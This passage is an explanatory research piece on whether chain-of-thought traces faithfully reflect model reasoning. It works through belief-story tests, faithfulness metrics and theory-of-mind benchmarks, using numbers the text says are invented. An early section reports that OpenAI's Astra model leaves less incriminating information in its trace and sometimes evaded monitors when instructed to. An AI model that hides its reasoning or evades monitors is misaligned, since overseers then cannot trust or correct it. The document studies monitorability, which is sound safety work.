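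### Does OpenAI's Astra use recurrent depth?

This became a public controversy in September 2026, two days before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. The Information's *OpenAI Technique in 'Astra' Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that a technique that improved the model's performance would also make it reveal less of its thinking. Kahn (2026) wrote in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?* that OpenAI had used the technique in part of the model. Several experts Kahn consulted worried less about Astra itself than about other companies copying the technique and taking it further.

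The closest thing to a primary source on the architecture is a statement by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, which Raschka quotes. Pachocki objected to "confused reporting" and wrote that the depth of OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". This limits the depth but leaves open how OpenAI achieved it, since, as Raschka points out, a model could be twice as deep because it loops or because it has twice as many layers. He thinks some form of looping is highly likely but notes that OpenAI had not officially confirmed it.

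Kahn also reports that OpenAI researchers said they had limited the use of looping to keep the model's reasoning legible. This would confirm that the released model uses some looping, but it is Kahn's paraphrase, and Pachocki does not say it in the statements the article quotes. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the model on 3 September, does not mention the architecture, and neither does the section on data and training in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The released version probably uses some recurrent depth, but the public evidence does not establish it.

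OpenAI confirmed that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to the safety overview, Astra is less likely to include incriminating information in its trace and could sometimes evade OpenAI's monitors when researchers told it to. The researchers found no sign of hidden messages in ordinary-looking text. Gizmodo reports that Korbak, who worked on alignment at OpenAI, attributed the decline in monitorability to more intelligent models, not to "architecture changes". Raschka adds that the decline mostly accompanied shorter, less informative traces, which a more capable model might produce with or without loops.

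Two months later, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) found in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that models reason better without a trace when pretraining has made them better at predicting text, and that some architectural changes also improve this ability. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can make models better at controlling what they write. Pachocki and colleagues expect monitoring through traces to become harder as models become more intelligent. Their account is compatible with the earlier statements, because architecture can contribute to a trend that would exist without it.

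Results on belief stories from one model may not hold for its successor. An older model may have needed to write down what Mara saw to solve a story that a newer one can easily solve without a trace, so the investigator has to measure accuracy without a trace again for each model. Outsiders cannot probe or patch Astra because OpenAI has not released its weights. But they can study open looped models, whose unwritten passes still leave activations to examine. The 3.5-billion-parameter model that Raschka describes lets the user choose the number of loops. An investigator could turn off its trace and ask first-, second- and third-order questions with 8, 32 and 64 loops. If accuracy on the nested questions rises with the number of loops, the extra passes are doing computation for which another model might need a trace.

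## Combining the test results into a verdict

The tests measure different things, so an investigator has to combine their results to judge a claim. One example is the claim that a model answers belief stories by filtering the facts to those the character knows. The numbers in this example are invented.

The investigator writes 200 matched pairs of stories like Mara's, where the two stories in each pair have different right answers. Coders read the trace for the false-belief story in each pair. The investigator then edits 100 of those traces and, in separate runs, adds a misleading cue to the prompts.

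| Test | Invented result | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trace shows filtering | 180 of 200 stories | 90% | 85% to 93% |
| Both members of a pair right | 160 of 200 pairs | 80% | 74% to 85% |
| Perspective edit flips the answer | 70 of 100 | 70% | 60% to 78% |
| Rewording edit flips the answer | 12 of 100 | 12% | 7% to 20% |
| Edit effect | 70% − 12% | 58 points | 47 to 69 points |
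| Trace mentions a cue that changed the answer | 5 of 20 | 25% | 11% to 47% |

The edit effect and its interval are

0.70 − 0.12 ± 1.96 × √(0.70 × 0.30 / 100 + 0.12 × 0.88 / 100) = 0.58 ± 0.11

This formula assumes that the two edits were made to separate sets of stories. If the same 100 stories received both, the interval depends on how many answers flipped after both edits. It could be as narrow as 48 to 68 points or as wide as 44 to 72.

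A formula of this kind is unreliable for the cue, with only 20 cases. The Wilson interval works better for small samples. With *p* = 0.25, *n* = 20 and *z* = 1.96, it is

[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*) = 0.29 ± 0.18

A model that guessed between two containers would get 25% of the pairs right, so a score of 80% is strong evidence that the model can tell the stories apart. But its traces look better than its answers. In 20 to 40 pairs, the model filters the facts in its trace but gets one of the two stories wrong.

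The investigator should also check that the cue caused the 20 changed answers. In *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026) collected problems that a model got wrong at first and right after a hint. When they asked again without the hint, the model solved 59% of these problems. Chance switches were more likely in their study because the hints gave the correct answer, while the cue here names a container the key was never in. If a neutral control sentence led to 4 switches to that container, chance could explain 4 of the 20 changed answers, and the corrected disclosure rate would be 0.25 / 0.8, or 31%.

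The interval of 11% to 47% doesn't account for uncertainty about how to score a mention. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) applied three scoring methods to the same 10,276 traces and got disclosure rates of 69.7%, 74.4% and 82.6%. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of 12 models by one method and seventh by another. The investigator should therefore publish the scoring rule and report two rates, one counting any mention of the cue and one counting only traces that give it as a reason.

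### The verdict

On these invented numbers, the written perspective influences many of the model's answers, and the trace is an incomplete account of what shaped them.

The 58% flip rate does not measure how many answers depend on the trace. The edit inserted a statement that the model had not written and that contradicted the story, and the model's own sentences may affect its answers less. Some of the 30 answers that didn't flip may also have depended on the trace, if the model corrected the inserted statement and answered from its correction.

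The verdict is also narrower than the original claim. The edit shows that answers depend on what the trace contains about Mara's view, but not that the model worked out her view by going through the facts and dropping some of them. The model might decide that Mara missed the move and then list facts to match. To test the claim about filtering, the investigator would have to edit the list of facts and see whether the model then writes a different viewpoint.

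A trace that omits a cue can still affect the answer, so "incomplete" describes it better than "unfaithful". Zaman and Srivastava ran two other tests on traces that did not mention a hint that had changed the answer. In the first, they replaced the whole trace with three dots, which changed more than 20% of the answers in many settings, and 60% for Llama-3.2-3B with one type of hint. In the second, they adjusted the model's weights to make it unlearn one reasoning step at a time, and checked whether its answer without a trace changed. For Llama-3.2-3B, at least half of the traces they could test this way contained a step whose unlearning changed the answer. Gemma-3-4B did better on the first test and worse on the second, so the choice of test could have changed the verdict on either model.

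### When the results conflict

The table lists the conclusions that different combinations of results allow. "Positive control" means the check with enforced filtering, where the answer has to depend on the selected facts.

| Results | Permitted conclusion | Still open |
|---|---|---|
| Traces filter, pairs right, edits change answers, cues disclosed | The written perspective influences answers, and the trace reports the cues tested | Influences that nobody tested |
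| The same, but cues omitted | The written perspective influences answers, and the trace is incomplete | What else the trace omits |
| Traces filter, pairs right, no edit effect, positive control works | The model can tell the stories apart, and its answers depend little on the edited sentences | Whether the trace accurately describes unwritten reasoning |
| The same, but positive control fails or is missing | The model can tell the stories apart | Whether its answers depend on the trace |
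| Traces filter, many pairs wrong, edits change answers | Answers follow the written perspective, but the model is unreliable | Whether it misreads stories or writes a stock explanation |
| Traces filter, many pairs wrong, no edit effect | The filtering text is not evidence of perspective-taking | What rule produces the answers |
| Traces don't filter, pairs right | The model can solve the stories without writing this strategy down | Whether it filters internally or does something else |
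| Perspective and rewording edits flip equally many answers | Interfering with the trace changes some answers | Whether the content of the edit matters |
| Cue changes no answers | The model resists this cue | Whether it would disclose a cue that it followed |

A trace can be correct even when editing it doesn't change the model's answer, because the model may work out Mara's view while reading the story and then describe it accurately in the trace. Changing the facts of the story would show whether the trace at least gives the right reasons.

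The conclusions for pairs that go wrong hold only if people agree on the right answers.

### How well the metrics detect known differences

A faithfulness metric can be wrong. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* tests metrics on pairs of explanations, one faithful and one unfaithful, created by changing what a model treats as true.

One version of a model receives the false fact that Rihanna is a researcher, and another the false fact that she is a lawyer. Both should answer "No" when asked whether Rihanna is a singer, but for different reasons. The explanation "Rihanna is a researcher, not a singer" is faithful to the first version and unfaithful to the second. A good metric should therefore score it higher than the lawyer explanation when applied to the first version. A metric's diagnosticity is the share of pairs in which it does this, with ties counted as half, so a metric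 that scored at random would get 0.5.

The table gives the results for five metrics that apply to traces. In each cell, the first score is for Qwen2.5-7B and the second for Gemma-2-9B.

| What the metric does | Fact-checking | Counting objects | Multi-step questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replaces the trace with dots | 0.828, 0.893 | 0.630, 0.843 | 0.682, 0.585 |
| Cuts the trace short | 0.756, 0.838 | 0.566, 0.724 | 0.468, 0.435 |
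| Adds a mistake | 0.534, 0.427 | 0.614, 0.579 | 0.542, 0.402 |
| Rewords the trace | 0.556, 0.525 | 0.425, 0.385 | 0.448, 0.525 |
| Compares which input words affect the trace and the answer | 0.559, 0.598 | 0.539, 0.506 | 0.442, 0.488 |

Replacing the trace with dots worked best, and on multi-step questions it was the only one of the five metrics that reliably beat chance. Adding a mistake, the metric most like the perspective edit, was often no better than chance. The paper also tested analogies, but there the models often didn't adopt the altered facts, perhaps because these contradicted well-known facts about capital cities.

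These scores measure the change in the probability of the original answer. When the researchers recorded only whether the answer flipped, the score for the dots on fact-checking fell from 0.828 to 0.500 for Qwen. This is probably because both explanations in a pair support the same answer, so removing either one rarely flips it. The perspective edit is more likely to cause a flip because it should lead to a different answer, "jar". Still, the drop is a good reason to record probabilities as well as flips.

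The results don't show that the invented 58-point effect is unreliable, because a metric that is poor at ranking two explanations of one answer may still detect an average difference across 100 stories. The study is also limited because it used two small models and mostly synthetic explanations, and it usually changed a "fact" by stating the new one in the prompt. The researchers checked whether a model assigned a higher probability to the matching explanation, which is only indirect evidence that it used the fact.

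An investigator could build a similar test from belief stories. In one version, Mara leaves before Tom moves the key. In the other, she stays in the room but is asleep. The answer is "drawer" both times, but "Mara had left the room" explains only the first. The investigator can try this sentence and "Mara was asleep" separately as the trace for each version, and check whether the metric scores the one that fits as better. As in the Rihanna example, this assumes that the model uses the fact in its prompt.

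Metrics also disagree with one another. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026) reports training three models to score better on particular metrics. Training for one metric that alters the text of the trace did not always improve scores on other such metrics. Training for metrics that remove reasoning steps from the model's weights improved scores more consistently. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis that covers this work, concludes that researchers should use the metrics together and not treat them as interchangeable. It adds that the "ground truth" used to test metrics still depends on the particular task and how the examples were constructed.

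Angdembay and colleagues told models to justify a given answer, then trained probes to detect the resulting traces from the models' activations. The probes succeeded in all seven models. But in the two models for which the researchers had human labels, the probes did not reliably detect traces that people had judged unfaithful.

### From an average to a single trace

An edit effect of 58 points could mean that the edit always changes the answer in 58 of 100 stories and never in the rest, or that it raises the chance of "jar" by 58 points in every story. Running each story once would not distinguish these cases, but running each edit 20 times on each story would. The repeated runs would also show which stories are responsible for the effect, such as those with more characters.

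Deciding whether to trust a single trace is harder. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) was designed for this problem and provides human labels for more than 1,000 individual traces from four models. Angdembay and colleagues used these labels to check several metrics. The table gives the probability that each metric rates a randomly chosen unfaithful trace as more suspicious than a randomly chosen faithful one, where 0.5 is again chance.

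| Signal | All traces | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer is wrong | 0.696 | | |
| Removing steps changes the answer's probability little | 0.349 | 0.333 | 0.470 |
| A language model judges the trace | 0.771 | 0.832 | 0.635 |

Checking whether the answer was wrong identified unfaithful traces better than removing steps did, because 69% of the traces labelled unfaithful ended in wrong answers. The step-removal metric tended to rate faithful traces as less faithful than unfaithful ones. Angdembay and colleagues suggest that a model which has really solved a problem can work out the answer again after losing a step, so the metric scores its trace as unfaithful. A model that is justifying an answer it could not reach alone may depend more on the text.

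By that reasoning, a capable model would score badly on Mara's story just because it could still answer correctly without the sentence about her absence. The metric and the human labels may also measure different things. Removing a step tests whether the answer causally depends on it, while a person reading a trace judges whether it looks like the reasoning behind the answer. The labels don't directly record that reasoning either, and the annotators may have known which answers were wrong.

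The language-model judge did better, but it was least accurate on wrong answers, where most of the problem lies. On those answers, none of the metrics that Angdembay and colleagues tested reliably beat chance, although the sample was too small to rule out modest effects. An investigator who has averaged results from 100 edited stories should therefore not use that average to certify the trace for another story.

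### What behaviour cannot settle

Two mechanisms can give the same answer in every test. A model that always names the last place where Mara saw the key would even change its answer after the perspective edit, because "Mara saw the move" changes where she last saw it. Adding a story in which someone tells her about the move would exclude this rule, but a more complicated rule might fit the larger set of tests just as well.

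Adding more stories can't reveal every difference between models. One model might keep a running record of each character's beliefs, while another might go back through the events only when it reaches the question. If both give the same answers to every possible story, their answers can't tell them apart. Editing their traces won't help either if their written reasoning is the same, so the investigator would need evidence from inside the models.

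A null result is also hard to interpret. If the perspective edit and the rewording edit each flipped 12 of 100 answers, the 95% interval for the difference would run from about −9 to 9 points, so the trace could still have a small effect. The edit may also have been weak, as the handwritten edits were in Macar and colleagues' experiments. The positive control rules out a broken procedure, but it can't show that a model treats inserted text the way it treats its own. A null result from handwritten edits is therefore worth retesting with resampled sentences.

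The verdict also applies only to the models and stories tested. If a model answered correctly in all 400 stories, its error rate on new stories of the same kind could still be as high as about 0.75%, by the statistical rule of three (3 divided by the number of trials). The 400 successes don't limit how high its error rate could be on other kinds of story. A new version of the model, a different effort setting or a longer story could each change whether the model needs the trace.

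### Stating a belief and acting on it

A verdict based on questions may not apply to what the model does, even for the same model and story. One sign of this is that Llama-3.1-8B recognised mental states better than it predicted behaviour, as Saxena and colleagues reported in October 2026. Each SimpleToM question has two possible answers, so guessing would score about 50%, but the model scored 28.9% on behaviour. It was probably predicting what someone who knew the facts would do.

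The size of the gap depended on the test. Across the three models studied, recognition exceeded application by 21 to 72 points on SimpleToM, but by at most 8.5 points on OpenToM. On DynToM, which follows mental states as they change over several scenes, Qwen2.5-7B scored 7 points higher on the application questions. Part of the gap may therefore reflect how hard each type of question is.

Help that makes a model better at one use of a belief can also make it worse at another. When Llama-3.1-8B was shown related questions with their answers, its accuracy on questions about behaviour rose from 28.9% to 66.0%, but its accuracy on whether the behaviour was reasonable fell from 26.2% to 14.0%. On DynToM, overall accuracy was still only 42.2% for Qwen and 22.0% for Llama when the models were given a table of the characters' mental states. All three models are small, and all the questions were multiple-choice.

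A model can use Mara's belief to predict where she will look, or to help her. To help, it has to realise, without being asked, that she needs to hear about the jar. *EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of ability by having language models control agents in a simulated house. The agents could enter different rooms, had private information and could send only a few messages. In one task, an agent learned which cabinet an object belonged in but told its partners only after they had put the object on the wrong one. At the end of each task, the researchers also asked the agents what their partners knew.

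On the hard half of the benchmark, none of the seven models completed any task in all three attempts, yet they averaged 45.0% on the belief questions. These figures are not directly comparable because the first requires success on all three attempts, so the next table uses the single-attempt average for both measures. All the figures except the 45.0% are plain averages of the seven models' published scores.

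| Tasks | Task completed | Belief questions right |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 18.7% | 19.1% |
| Hard | 5.2% | 45.0% |

The large gap appears only on the hard tasks. An automated system wrote both the standard and hard tasks using earlier tasks as examples. For the hard set, more of the examples were tasks that models had failed, which may have created some of the gap. Gemini Pro completed 39.2% of the standard tasks but answered only 27.5% of their belief questions correctly. A model can apparently act successfully without being able to report what its partner knows, as well as the reverse.

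The failures are better evidence that the models have trouble using beliefs. The researchers kept only tasks that agents could complete when everyone had all the information, so the physical actions alone were not too hard. They examined 40 failures by hand and attributed 37 to poor handling of who knew what. In 8 of the 40, an agent finished its action but never made sure that the teammate who needed to know had learned of it. The seven models, which include GPT-5.4 and o3, are no longer the strongest, and the researchers counted missing runs as failures for three of them.

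The investigator could extend the invented verdict from answers to actions by having the model send Mara one message before she returns, saying either that the key is in the jar or that Tom has watered the plant. In the version where Mara watched the move and then left, she already knows where the key is, so the message about it would be useless to her. If the model mentions the jar only when she missed the move, it is using what she knows. The investigator can then change "Mara did not see the move" to "Mara saw the move" in the trace and check whether the model switches from the message about the key to the one about the plant.
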